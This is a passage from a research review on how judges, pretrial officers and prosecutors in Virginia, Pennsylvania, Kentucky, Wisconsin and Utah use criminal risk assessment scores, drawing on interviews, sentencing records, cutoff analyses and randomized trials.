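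Robson calls New Jersey's arrangement "institutional algorithmic aversion". Algorithm aversion normally means a person's reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, even when it is more accurate than unaided judgment. In New Jersey, the reluctance is partly written into the law, which requires courts to produce a score but gives judges several reasons to depart from it. A judge who departs from the score may have no personal dislike of algorithms. Legal limits also apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, where the Supreme Court has forbidden judges to rely on a score for some purposes.

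Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments*, also looked for reasons other than the judge's own thinking. They gave 146 people who work in criminal courts three short fictional cases with randomly varied details, and asked how likely they were to release the defendant on recognizance (a promise to return to court), set bail, order supervision or order detention. Participants were less likely to choose recognizance when the defendant had no lawyer at the first hearing, and when the court had a traditional bail system. Adding structured guidelines did not change how likely they were to choose recognizance or bail.

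Knes and colleagues conclude that older court practices limit how much people consider risk assessments. If so, a judge might accept a low score and still set bail because that is what the court always does. But only 8.3 percent of the participants were judges, about a dozen at most, while 37 percent were defense attorneys, so the results are better evidence about court professionals in general than about why judges depart from scores. The participants were also responding to hypothetical cases, without the pressure of a crowded calendar or press coverage.

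### Changing the score before the judge sees it

Judges may also depart from a score that differs slightly from the one the tool would produce. Riley studied the staff who prepare pretrial assessments. She interviewed 26 supervisors, data analysts and other pretrial workers in 11 states, and then 48 people in Virginia, mostly pretrial officers and their supervisors. Only one of the 74 interviewees was a judge. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and went into two jails.

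Virginia's pretrial tool, the VPRAI, is separate from the NVRA, which the state's judges receive at sentencing. A pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail, checks the records and adds up points. The total gives a risk level, which a chart combines with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. All 35 of the state's pretrial agencies use the same tool and manual, so Riley could look for differences that came from the staff.

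She found that even officers in the same office defined risk factors differently. One told her that a defendant counted as employed with 20 hours of work a week, whether or not they paid taxes on it. A colleague said the threshold was 30 hours and odd jobs did not count. A defendant who did 25 hours of casual work a week could therefore get a different score depending on which officer came to the jail. Officers also disagreed on what counted as a history of drug abuse. One looked for convictions, counseling or failed tests, while another relied on conversation with the defendant.

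These officers were interpreting a vague manual, but some also adjusted answers on purpose. One said that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, "I will go back and play with it and change it" to see whether the result changed. It usually didn't, and when it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answer.

Officers could also override the recommendation openly by giving the court a short written explanation. State guidelines limit these overrides to 15 percent of recommendations. Officers could avoid this limit by leaving the tool's recommendation in place and adding a note about aggravating or mitigating circumstances. Riley classifies such behavior by whether a rule governs it, whether it leaves a record that identifies the officer, who can see it, and whether it breaks an explicit rule. The table applies the same concerns to what a judge receives.

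| What staff do | What reaches the judge | What the file would show |
|---|---|---|
| Formally override the recommendation | The staff's recommendation and a short justification | An override, which counts toward the 15 percent limit |
| Add a note about the circumstances | The tool's recommendation and the note | A note but no override |
| Change or reinterpret an answer about work or drugs | A score that looks like any other | Probably no sign of the change |
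| Report that the defendant refused the interview | No score, and perhaps a remark about cooperation | A missing score |

The last row matters because judges may hold a missing score against the defendant, as a public defender told Riley. But the defendant may never have refused an interview. Pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff reported refusals to avoid arranging interviews.

Officers overrode the tool for different reasons. One recommended against releasing homeless people who used heroin every day because she feared they would die. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses. Others feared blame. One officer recommended no bond for people charged with rape, regardless of the tool's result, in case someone committed another rape after release. The officer explained, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me."

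That officer wanted the judge to make the risky decision, but a judge who fears newspaper coverage may be glad to follow the officer. If the judge then detains the defendant, a researcher comparing the ruling with the tool's original recommendation would count a departure, even though the judge followed the advice they received. The opposite error can occur when an officer changes an answer so that the tool recommends release. If the judge agrees, the records show adherence to a tool that would have recommended detention without the change.

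Some states give staff less discretion over risk scores. Kentucky calculates its pretrial scores in state-run call centers, using a tool that needs no interview. But its pretrial officers also write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and history of drug use, and can emphasize facts that favor release or detention. Elsewhere, the head of pretrial services took cake to the judges' meetings and arranged for her staff's written accounts to be included in the case files. This might increase judges' trust in the scores more than a more accurate formula would. In Esthappan's study, judges were more skeptical of the scores in the Southern county, where they hardly knew the officers who prepared them.

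How far this carries over to sentencing depends on the tool. Staff have little to interpret in Pennsylvania's and Virginia's sentencing tools, which rely mostly on recorded facts, but more in COMPAS, which draws partly on an interview. The pre-sentence report gives a probation officer at least as much room for persuasion as a pretrial report does.

### What an observer sees and what an interviewer hears

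Esthappan was able to compare what one judge said about the tool with how she later ruled. Several months after Judge Garcia complained that the tool ignored extended magazines, Esthappan watched her decide six cases within half an hour, using the same script as other judges. The seventh defendant was charged with battery involving an extended magazine, and his lawyer argued for release because of his low score. Judge Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, explaining that the charge outweighed the score.

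The interview suggests that the judge's outburst was more than impatience with the lawyer, and the courtroom observation supports her claim that she departed from scores in such cases. Together they are fairly convincing, though they concern one judge and one defendant. Pruss had no similar check on what the Pennsylvania judges said.

Courtroom observation can also mislead researchers about how often judges use a tool. Most of the hearings that Esthappan attended began with a statement such as "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." Counting such mentions would overstate the tool's use, as the interviews and the judges' habit of saying "despite" the score before ruling against it show. Nor does a judge's silence about the score mean that the judge ignored it. Some judges study the file before the hearing, and a judge who has read the score and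 agrees with it may see no reason to mention it.

Interviews are better than courtroom observation at showing what a judge pays attention to. An observer in court would find it almost impossible to detect Judge Williams's disregard for middling scores, because she would hear every score and rule on every case. Judge Hall's use of scores as cover would look exactly like sincere reliance. He had little to gain by admitting it, so his admission is more credible than a general statement that he finds the tool helpful.

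Riley learned of the 20-hour and 30-hour rules because she visited an office after interviewing one of its officers by video, and happened to speak to his colleague. If she had stopped at the interview, she would have had only one confident account of how the agency scored employment. Observing or interviewing only judges would not have uncovered the rules either. Researchers who want to know whether a sentencing judge follows a score should probably also spend time with the person who fills in the form.

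Esthappan recommends analyzing courtroom transcripts to measure how scores relate to decisions. Transcripts would cover far more hearings than one person can attend, and a second reader could check the first reader's coding, which is rarely possible with field notes. Coders could record who first mentioned the score, whether the judge mentioned it before or after announcing the decision, and what reason the judge gave for departing from it. They could also compare judges who heard similar arguments about similar defendants.

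Transcripts would still not show whether the score caused the decision, as the judge's two accounts of the Loomis sentence illustrate. A transcript of a Pennsylvania sentencing might contain nothing about the tool for researchers to code, because the tool's note is on a form that nobody has to read aloud.

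## Sentencing records: measuring the gap between recommendation and decision

Sentencing records cover thousands of cases and don't depend on what judges are willing to admit, though they don't show what a judge read or thought. Virginia's are especially useful because its courts send every sentencing worksheet to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, whose *Sentencing Guidelines Data* include the eligibility factors, points and recommendation from each NVRA form. Researchers can use them to measure how often the sentence matches the recommendation.

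Agreement between a risk tool's recommendation and a judge's decision is only one possible sign that the tool influenced the judge. Researchers have used four measures, and each can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | What researchers compare | Main weakness as evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence rate | The recommendation and the sentence in each case | A judge can match the tool without reading it |
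| Comparison across risk categories | How often low-risk and higher-risk people get an alternative sentence | Judges see the same criminal records that produce the score |
| Before-and-after change | Sentences before and after the tool arrived | Other things may change too, and opposite effects can cancel out |
| Jump at the cutoff | People who score just below and just above the cutoff | It covers only people near the cutoff |

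### Virginia's adherence rate in fiscal 2016

*Judging Risk*, an article from the research project behind the 2017 survey of Virginia's judges, reports that 8,443 people qualified for the NVRA in fiscal 2016.

| | Low risk | Higher risk | No form on record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received an alternative sentence | 1,433 (42.2%) | 941 (23.4%) | 408 (39.7%) | 2,782 |
| Did not receive one | 1,963 | 3,079 | 619 | 5,661 |
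| Total | 3,396 | 4,020 | 1,027 | 8,443 |

The adherence rate depends on which cases are counted. Judges followed 42.2 percent of the tool's recommendations for an alternative. They also agreed with the tool when they gave a higher-risk person no alternative. Together, these two kinds of agreement account for 4,512 of the 7,416 scored cases, or 61 percent.

The share of low-risk people who received an alternative to prison also depends on whether jail counts as one. Of the 1,433 who received an alternative, 680 went to jail. Jail is still a real reduction, because these terms last a year at most and the median prison sentence for the relevant offences was 30 months. But if jail is not counted as an alternative, the share falls from 42 to 22 percent.

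The table's rows and columns add up, but it has 629 more scored cases than the 6,787 risk forms the article says the commission received. If the table includes 629 cases too many, the true match rate could be anywhere from 57 to 66 percent, depending on which cases they are. The article also calls the higher-risk group "violent offenders", which must be a slip, since the tool excludes anyone with a violent felony conviction.

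Adherence rates can also vary widely with the type of case. From 2021 to 2023, New York City judges followed the pretrial tool's recommendations to release people on their own recognizance in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases, according to a 2025 report by the Data Collaborative for Justice quoted in *Courts and trials*, the Prison Policy Initiative's list of research. Judges release most people charged with minor crimes anyway, so the higher rate for misdemeanors probably doesn't mean that they trust the tool nearly three times as much in those cases.

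### How often judges would match the tool by chance

Some of Virginia's 61 percent would occur even if judges gave out alternatives at random. In the scored cases, the tool recommended an alternative for 45.8 percent of people, and judges gave one to 32.0 percent. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would agree in this share of cases:

(0.458 × 0.320) + (0.542 × 0.680) = 0.515

The first product is the chance that both favor an alternative, and the second is the chance that neither does. About 52 percent of decisions would therefore match by luck. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

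κ = (0.608 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.19

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.19 is low. A judge who never granted an alternative would have matched the tool in 54 percent of the scored cases, only seven percentage points less than Virginia's judges did.

Even the agreement beyond chance doesn't prove that judges used the tool. Virginia's formula relies mostly on age and criminal record, which judges can see for themselves, so a judge who never opened the form could produce almost exactly Virginia's figures. For example, such a judge might sentence 1,000 people, half with short records and half with long ones, and give alternatives to 45 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. If the tool rated 400 of the people with short records and 50 of those with long records as low-risk, the judge would have given alternatives to 190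 of the 450 low-risk people (42 percent) and 135 of the 550 higher-risk people (25 percent).

People with no form on record received alternatives 39.7 percent of the time, nearly as often as people whom the tool had rated low-risk. If the form were the main reason for leniency, alternatives should have been rarer in the cases without one.

But prosecutors prepared the guidelines paperwork in 83 percent of the cases without a form, compared with 53 percent of the cases with one. Written plea agreements were also more common in the cases without a form, at 62 percent compared with 39 percent. In many of these cases, the lawyers had probably settled the sentence before anyone thought about the risk worksheet. *Judging Risk* raises the possibility that lawyers sometimes considered the tool in negotiations without filing the form, which can't be ruled out from the records.

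### Differences between judges

Rates varied widely around the 42 percent average. *Judging Risk* reports that individual judges gave alternatives to between 7 and 85 percent of their low-risk defendants and between 0 and 60 percent of their higher-risk ones. Among the state's 31 judicial circuits, the rate for low-risk defendants ranged from 22 to 67 percent.

Luck explains part of the spread between judges. With 161 judges and 3,396 low-risk cases, the average judge had only about 21 such cases in the year. If every judge had the same 42 percent chance of granting an alternative in each case, about one judge in 20 would still grant alternatives in less than 21 percent or more than 63 percent of cases. The rate for a judge with only a few cases could be much further from 42 percent.

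But chance can't explain all of the variation between judges. In a policy brief on Virginia and Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the strictest Virginia judges diverted around 20 percent of low-risk offenders to alternatives, while the most lenient diverted almost 70 percent. The median was about 40 percent. This range is narrower than the one in *Judging Risk*, but a low-risk defendant's chance of an alternative could still more than triple depending on the judge.

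However, a judge who often gives alternatives to low-risk defendants doesn't necessarily rely heavily on the tool. Suppose one judge gives alternatives to 60 percent of low-risk defendants and 58 percent of higher-risk ones, while another gives them to 25 percent and 5 percent. The first judge follows far more of the tool's recommendations but hardly distinguishes between the groups, and may just be lenient. The second judge's sentences differ much more by risk category.

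### Treatment programs and the missing alternatives

Virginia judges told researchers that they often had nowhere to send low-risk people. To test this, researchers compared data on mental health and substance abuse treatment in the state's judicial districts with sentences there. The availability of treatment in a district had a substantial correlation with how often its judges imposed alternatives that did not involve jail.

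This supports the judges' explanation, but a correlation across a few dozen districts could have other explanations. For example, communities that pay for treatment may also elect more lenient prosecutors. Stevenson and Doleac found that diversion rates were low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties, where one would expect more programs, and that the rates did not correlate strongly with population density.

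The 2016 figures also suggest that scarcity is only part of the explanation. Judges gave 2,374 alternatives to people who had a score, and 941 of these went to people in the higher-risk group. If all 2,374 had gone to low-risk people, 70 percent of the low-risk group would have received one, and 86 percent of decisions would have matched the tool. This reallocation isn't fully realistic, since a place in one county's drug program doesn't help a defendant in another. A judge may also reasonably think that treatment does more good for someone likely to reoffend, but that would be a disagreement with the tool's purpose, which more funding wouldn't resolve.

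### The jump at the cutoff

To show that the recommendation itself changed a sentence, researchers need to compare people who are alike in everything except the recommendation. The cutoff makes this possible because a person one point below it gets a checked box on the guidelines cover sheet, "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and a person one point above it doesn't. Their records may differ very little, so a sudden difference in sentences at the cutoff probably comes from the recommendation. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

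Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used this method and others to study what happened when Virginia adopted the NVRA statewide in July 2002. They had the commission's records of all felony sentences since 1995, which they matched to court records to learn defendants' race and gender. They left out the circuits that had piloted the tool. In Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper of the same title, the basic equation for the cutoff is:

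outcome = a + b × score + c × above + d × (score × above) + controls

Here "above" is 1 for people above the cutoff and 0 for people below it. The terms b and d allow sentences to rise gradually with the score, at a different rate on each side of the cutoff. The term c is the jump at the cutoff. A judge's ordinary reaction to a longer criminal record shouldn't produce this jump.

The working paper found that people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. Stevenson and Doleac's 2023 online appendix to the published article reports a difference in sentence length of 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.2 to 3.3 months. The estimate is based on 9,404 people with scores in the tool's first two years.

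This is the best evidence that the NVRA affected sentences, because it doesn't rely on anyone's account of their own behavior. But the effect was limited. For every 100 people just below the cutoff, the recommendation kept roughly six out of jail or prison. It didn't change whether most of the others were locked up.

The comparison would fail if whoever filled in the form adjusted the points to get a particular result, as one pretrial officer in Riley's study described doing. Stevenson and Doleac checked for this and found no obvious pile-up of scores on one side of the cutoff, though the scores are unevenly spread, which makes a pile-up harder to spot. Age, race, gender, recent convictions and the guidelines' recommended sentence showed no sudden change at the cutoff either.

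The method doesn't show who responded to the recommendation. The risk assessment result is available during plea negotiations, and Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that prosecutors strongly influence sentences. A judge's sentences could show a jump at the cutoff even if the judge never reads the form, because the local prosecutor may offer better deals to people with the box checked.

### Changes after the tool arrived

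A jump at the cutoff doesn't show whether the tool reduced incarceration, as intended. The simplest test is to compare the years before and after statewide adoption. Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief reports that the share of eligible offenders who were diverted went from 34 to 33 percent, while the share incarcerated went from 81 to 82 percent. The shares can total more than 100 percent because a person diverted from prison to jail counts in both. If judges had followed the recommendations, the diversion rate could have risen by up to 25 percent.

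In the working paper, judges granted 44 percent of the diversions that the tool recommended. But before the tool existed, they were already diverting 34 percent of all eligible people, and presumably a larger share of those with short records. Judges would therefore probably have granted most of the recommended diversions they approved even without the tool.

A plain before-and-after comparison could still mislead if all sentences in Virginia were getting harsher at the time. For their main estimate, Stevenson and Doleac therefore used people convicted of felonies that the tool didn't cover as a comparison group:

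effect = (change among eligible people) − (change among ineligible people)

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool. In support of this assumption, the working paper reports that the groups' trends didn't diverge before 2002 and that prosecutors didn't start bringing more or fewer eligible cases when the tool arrived.

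The appendix reports results from about 64,600 cases sentenced in fiscal years 2001 to 2004. In an analysis that allows for similarities among cases from the same circuit, the chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from a 0.7-point fall to a 2.7-point rise. The tool might therefore have reduced incarceration very slightly, but it probably did not produce the large reduction that lawmakers wanted. The share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points, with a range from a 0.2-point fall to a 1.8-point rise. The published article concludes that there were no detectable benefits for public safety or incarceration.

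The jump at the cutoff suggests that the tool influenced sentences, even though the total number of alternatives stayed the same. If more low-risk people received alternatives, fewer higher-risk people must have received them. Judges, or the lawyers negotiating with them, seem to have treated the unchecked box as a reason for a harsher sentence.

Scores don't exist for people sentenced before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac predicted them from the records. After Virginia adopted the risk tool, sentences became about 10 percent longer for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and about 7 percent shorter for the fifth with the lowest. Since the average sentence was around 11 months, those changes amount to about a month or less. Their appendix shows that the link between predicted risk and sentence length also became roughly a quarter stronger after adoption.

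The same pattern was more surprising with Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, which can only raise the top of the recommended range. After it was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences fell by about 24 percent, according to the working paper. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, a possibility several judges raised with them. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly, and sex offenders were only about 3 percent of the sample.

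### Leniency toward young defendants

If judges had shifted jail and prison time toward the people most likely to commit new crimes, the NVRA should have reduced reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac argue that this didn't happen mainly because judges refused to treat youth as a danger sign. In the version of the tool used until 2013, being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations added only nine. Yet many judges see immaturity as a reason for a milder sentence.

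The working paper compares people with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. Those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive a diversion than older people, whether or not the tool had recommended one. Their sentences were also about 23 percent shorter in an appendix analysis that further adjusts for the judge. Women and unemployed people also received shorter sentences than others with the same score.

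Judges' departures from the tool look more like disagreement than error. In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges departed because they could tell who was dangerous. They built a risk measure from the records and found that it didn't predict when judges departed. This is limited evidence against that explanation, because the measure reflects only what is in the records, so the test could miss something a judge had correctly noticed about a defendant in court.

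Adopting the tool made defendants under 23 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. They would have fared much worse if judges had followed the tool strictly.

The appendix shows that Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The working paper found no sign that the tool had widened the racial gap statewide, but in the courts that responded most to the cutoff, the chance of incarceration for Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants. That estimate is statistically weak, and those courts may be unusual in other ways.

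The tool doesn't predict recidivism very well, which is another reason public safety didn't improve. Its area under the curve is 0.579, and guessing would score 0.5. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built from many more facts, including race, reached only 0.591. They conclude that the state's tool is sound by comparison, and they attribute the low figures partly to how similar the eligible offenders are. But even the much more complex model barely improves on guessing, so a judge who sets the score aside doesn't lose much information.

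### Fading use

In the working paper, the jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, fiscal 2003 and 2004, and was already smaller in the two-year window starting one year later. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The jump should have grown if judges had come to trust the tool with experience. The share of low-risk people who received a diversion also fell gradually, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017.

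They offer two explanations. One is that the tool was new in 2002 and training sessions kept reminding people of it. The other is that judges tried it and didn't find it useful. Both could be true, and the records can't be used to separate them. There may also still be a jump even though it can't be distinguished from zero, since two years of cases is a fairly small sample for this method.

Still, the decline casts doubt on judges' answers to the 2017 survey, in which about five in six respondents said they always or usually considered the NVRA. They may well have looked at it, but if it regularly changed their decisions, people just below the cutoff should have kept getting noticeably lighter sentences than people just above it.

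The adherence rate has since recovered. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, the tool recommended an alternative in 49 percent of scored cases in fiscal 2025, and judges imposed one in 49.3 percent of those. Judges may be relying on the tool again, but the number of scored cases had also fallen to 4,225, a little over half the 2016 figure. The people who still qualify may be those judges would give alternatives anyway. A new estimate of the jump at the cutoff would be much more informative than the higher adherence rate.

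### What full adherence would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the NVRA. For people who had scores, they replaced the actual sentence with the one the tool implied, then repeated their before-and-after comparison. The results depend heavily on what counts as following the tool.

| Rule in the simulation | Effect on the chance of incarceration | Effect on sentence length |
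|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison for any low-risk person | Down 19 points | About 40% shorter |
| No incarceration for low-risk people facing jail, and 12 months in jail for those facing prison | Down 7 points | About 12% shorter |
| The second rule, plus an average sentence for each higher-risk person, given their score and recommended range | Up 5 points | About 20% shorter |

The third rule raises incarceration, probably because an average sentence is almost never zero, so the rule gives jail time to some higher-risk people whom judges did not jail. The first two rules better reflect what the legislature intended. Under either of them, incarceration in Virginia would have fallen substantially if judges had followed the tool.

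In the working paper's simulation of full adherence, people under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older people, almost four times the actual change. The relative chance of incarceration for Black defendants would have risen by 3.7 points, but this result shrinks and loses statistical significance when the simulation gives low-risk people facing prison a short jail term instead of no incarceration.

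The simulation can't show how much crime full adherence would have prevented or caused, because nobody knows what imprisoned people would have done if they had been free. It also assumes that charging and plea bargaining would have stayed the same. If low-risk people could count on staying out of jail, prosecutors would have had less to offer them in exchange for a guilty plea, and might have brought charges that the tool doesn't cover.

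### Report orders in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's tool recommends that judges seek more information rather than a particular sentence, so its first measurable effect should be on how often they order pre-sentence reports. The 2019 outside review included a chart, reproduced by Pruss, projecting that counties' very different rates of ordering reports would become more alike if judges followed the tool's flags when ordering them. But when the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing analyzed the early data in 2021, it found that ordering rates had not changed and that the tool had not affected sentencing.

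How much this rules out depends on how much the tool could have changed the overall rate of reports. Judges ordered reports in fewer than a third of cases before the tool was introduced, and the Commission estimated that it would flag about 22 percent of people. Suppose judges had already been ordering reports for 30 percent of the people the tool would flag. If every judge then followed the note, that share would rise to 100 percent and the rate for all cases would rise by about 15 percentage points, which would be obvious in the data. If only one judge in ten followed it, the overall rate would rise by about 1.5 points, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

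The Commission's finding is therefore strong evidence against widespread use, but only weak evidence against use by a small minority of judges. It fits well with Pruss's interviews. The pandemic could also have reduced report orders and so hidden a small rise caused by the note.

### Kentucky's bail reform

Kentucky put more pressure on its judges than Virginia or Pennsylvania did, though over bail rather than sentencing. A 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate risk, though judges could still decide otherwise.

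Stevenson and Doleac estimate in their brief that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always accepted the default. It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years had fallen below its pre-reform level. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, with individual judges ranging from almost none to more than 70 percent.

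In 2013 the Kentucky Supreme Court adopted a new tool, the Public Safety Assessment, and ordered judges to speed up the release of people with low or moderate scores. Judges who imposed cash bail anyway had to give written reasons, but some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". In a separate study of more than 1.5 million Kentucky cases, Stevenson found that releases rose again after this order, then declined again. By 2015 the release rate was lower than before the 2011 law.

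Pruss cites research on Kentucky in which judges set aside recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. An average adherence rate would not show this difference, just as Virginia's does not show the leniency toward young people.

The Kentucky figures compare the state only with its own past, so something other than the tool could have lowered release rates. The same caution applies to apparent successes such as New Jersey's, where the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. The reform also changed much else, so the fall alone doesn't show that judges followed the scores.

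Even so, two separate rises that both faded are hard to dismiss as coincidence. The second came with a requirement that judges explain their decisions. Six in ten of the Virginia judges who answered the 2017 survey expected a similar requirement to produce more alternative sentences, but in Kentucky a two-word explanation was enough.

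## Experiments with judges and lawyers

Interviews and adherence rates can't show what a judge would have decided without a risk score. Researchers can find out, at least on average, by leaving it to chance which cases come with one. With enough cases, the two groups will contain much the same mix of crimes, criminal records and judges, so a difference in decisions that is too large to be luck must come from the score:

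effect of providing the score = average decision with it − average decision without it

Stevenson and Doleac made a similar comparison in Virginia, but only for defendants whose scores were close to the tool's cutoff. A randomized experiment can cover defendants with any score.

Even with random assignment, an experiment measures only the effect of giving a judge a score. If the decisions don't change, the judge may not have read the score, may have read it and dismissed it, or may have already agreed with it.

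### Judges sentencing fictional defendants

The simplest experiments use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of invented cases. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges with criminal sentencing experience to sentence a fictional defendant. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the judge received a risk assessment.

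Judges who received the risk assessment were less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant. However, the assessment led to harsher sentences for the poor defendant, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study. One possible explanation is that judges sympathize with poor defendants when thinking about blame, but see poverty as a warning sign when a score directs their attention to future crime.

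Opposite effects like these can make it look as if judges ignored a score. If a score lowers the chance of incarceration by 10 percentage points for affluent defendants and raises it by 10 points for an equal number of poor ones, the average effect is zero. A researcher who didn't record wealth would wrongly conclude that the score made no difference.

The experiment can detect only fairly large effects. If each judge read one version and the four groups were equal in size, each group had 85 judges, and the difference between any two would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Vignette experiments don't always find an effect. Jonnson and Viljoen added a risk rating to a vignette about a fictional adolescent and found no significant change.

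Vignettes also overstate how much judges use risk tools in court, because the researcher puts the score in front of them. A judge who has agreed to read a page about an invented defendant will almost certainly notice a risk assessment on it, but several of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed couldn't find their tool's note on a form they handled regularly. A vignette also leaves out most of the other things a judge considers in a real case, such as the lawyers' arguments, the plea agreement and the defendant's own words. Skeem and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a score can change a sentence once a judge has read it, but it is little help in estimating how often judges read one.

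### A randomized trial in Dane County

Researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab and Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* as the first randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. It took place at first appearance hearings, where a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail.

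A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived. The clerk's office provided a printout only for even-numbered cases, with the person's scores, a bail recommendation and the criminal history they were based on. Prosecutors couldn't see which number was coming next, so they couldn't time a case to get or avoid a score.

Random assignment also kept other changes in the court from biasing the comparison. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* mentions that the county changed the timing of initial court appearances early in the project. That change would have affected cases with and without a printout alike.

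In the first year's data, which covered 1,891 people, the printout seemed to make almost no difference. Commissioners gave signature bonds to 705 of the 948 people with a printout and to 705 of the 943 without one.

However, staff had calculated a recommendation in every case, even when the commissioner didn't receive it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used these withheld recommendations to count how often the commissioner's decisions matched them anyway. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

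| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The printout made some decisions more lenient and others harsher, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. The share of decisions that matched the printout rose by 5.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 10 points.

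Commissioners matched the recommendation almost as often when they couldn't see it, so most of the 75.5 percent match rate would have occurred without the printout. Virginia's records don't allow such a direct comparison because the tool's result was available in every scored case.

The full 30 months of data, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirmed a modest effect. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the tool's result was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

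These changes in bail had no detectable effect on what happened afterward. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the tool and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, time in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. Griffin and colleagues think this is probably because the tool predicted poorly in Dane County and bail itself rarely changed behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If that is right, a court could follow a risk tool closely without any visible effect on crime, so an unchanged crime rate is poor evidence that judges aren't using the tool.

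Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the tool made decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then caused trouble. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because printouts were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without one, and they found no significant improvement. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the commissioners made, mostly by requiring cash bail unnecessarily. So commissioners who set the recommendation aside were not generally making worse decisions.

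### What the Dane County result leaves open

The trial doesn't show how often commissioners read the printout. The effect of providing a score depends on both reading and persuasion:

effect of providing the score = share of cases in which the judge reads it × average effect when the judge does

Reading a printout raised the match rate by 5.6 points if commissioners read every one, or by about 11 points if they read only half. The results fit both possibilities, which would call for different remedies in a court that wanted judges to use the tool more.

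The formula also assumes that an unread printout has no effect. That may be wrong, because the prosecution and defense also had access to the results, according to Griffin and colleagues. A prosecutor could have asked for cash bail because of a high score, and the commissioner could have agreed without reading the printout.

Ramos Maqueda (2025), in *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*, registered an experiment that gives prosecutors risk scores and compares what they do when they believe only they have the score with what they do when they believe judges and others have it too. A prosecutor might ignore a score in private but feel obliged to mention it if the judge can see it.

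Commissioners saw the tool's results in half their cases. They might have learned which factors it uses and started weighing age and missed court dates the same way in the other half, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect. Imai and colleagues report evidence that seeing the results in one case didn't affect decisions in others, though gradual learning would be hard to detect.

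The result may also depend on who was deciding. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data in simulations, replacing the original decisions with those of several invented judges who respond to the score to different degrees. The simulations test how such differences could change the estimated effect. They aren't evidence about real judges, but they are a reason not to assume that the 5.6-point figure applies in other courts.

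### A larger trial in Utah

The Access to Justice Lab ran similar trials elsewhere. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one from four Utah counties. It covers 9,855 first arrests, over five times as many cases as the early Dane County data. The trial randomized whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, and defendants stayed in the same group if they were arrested again.

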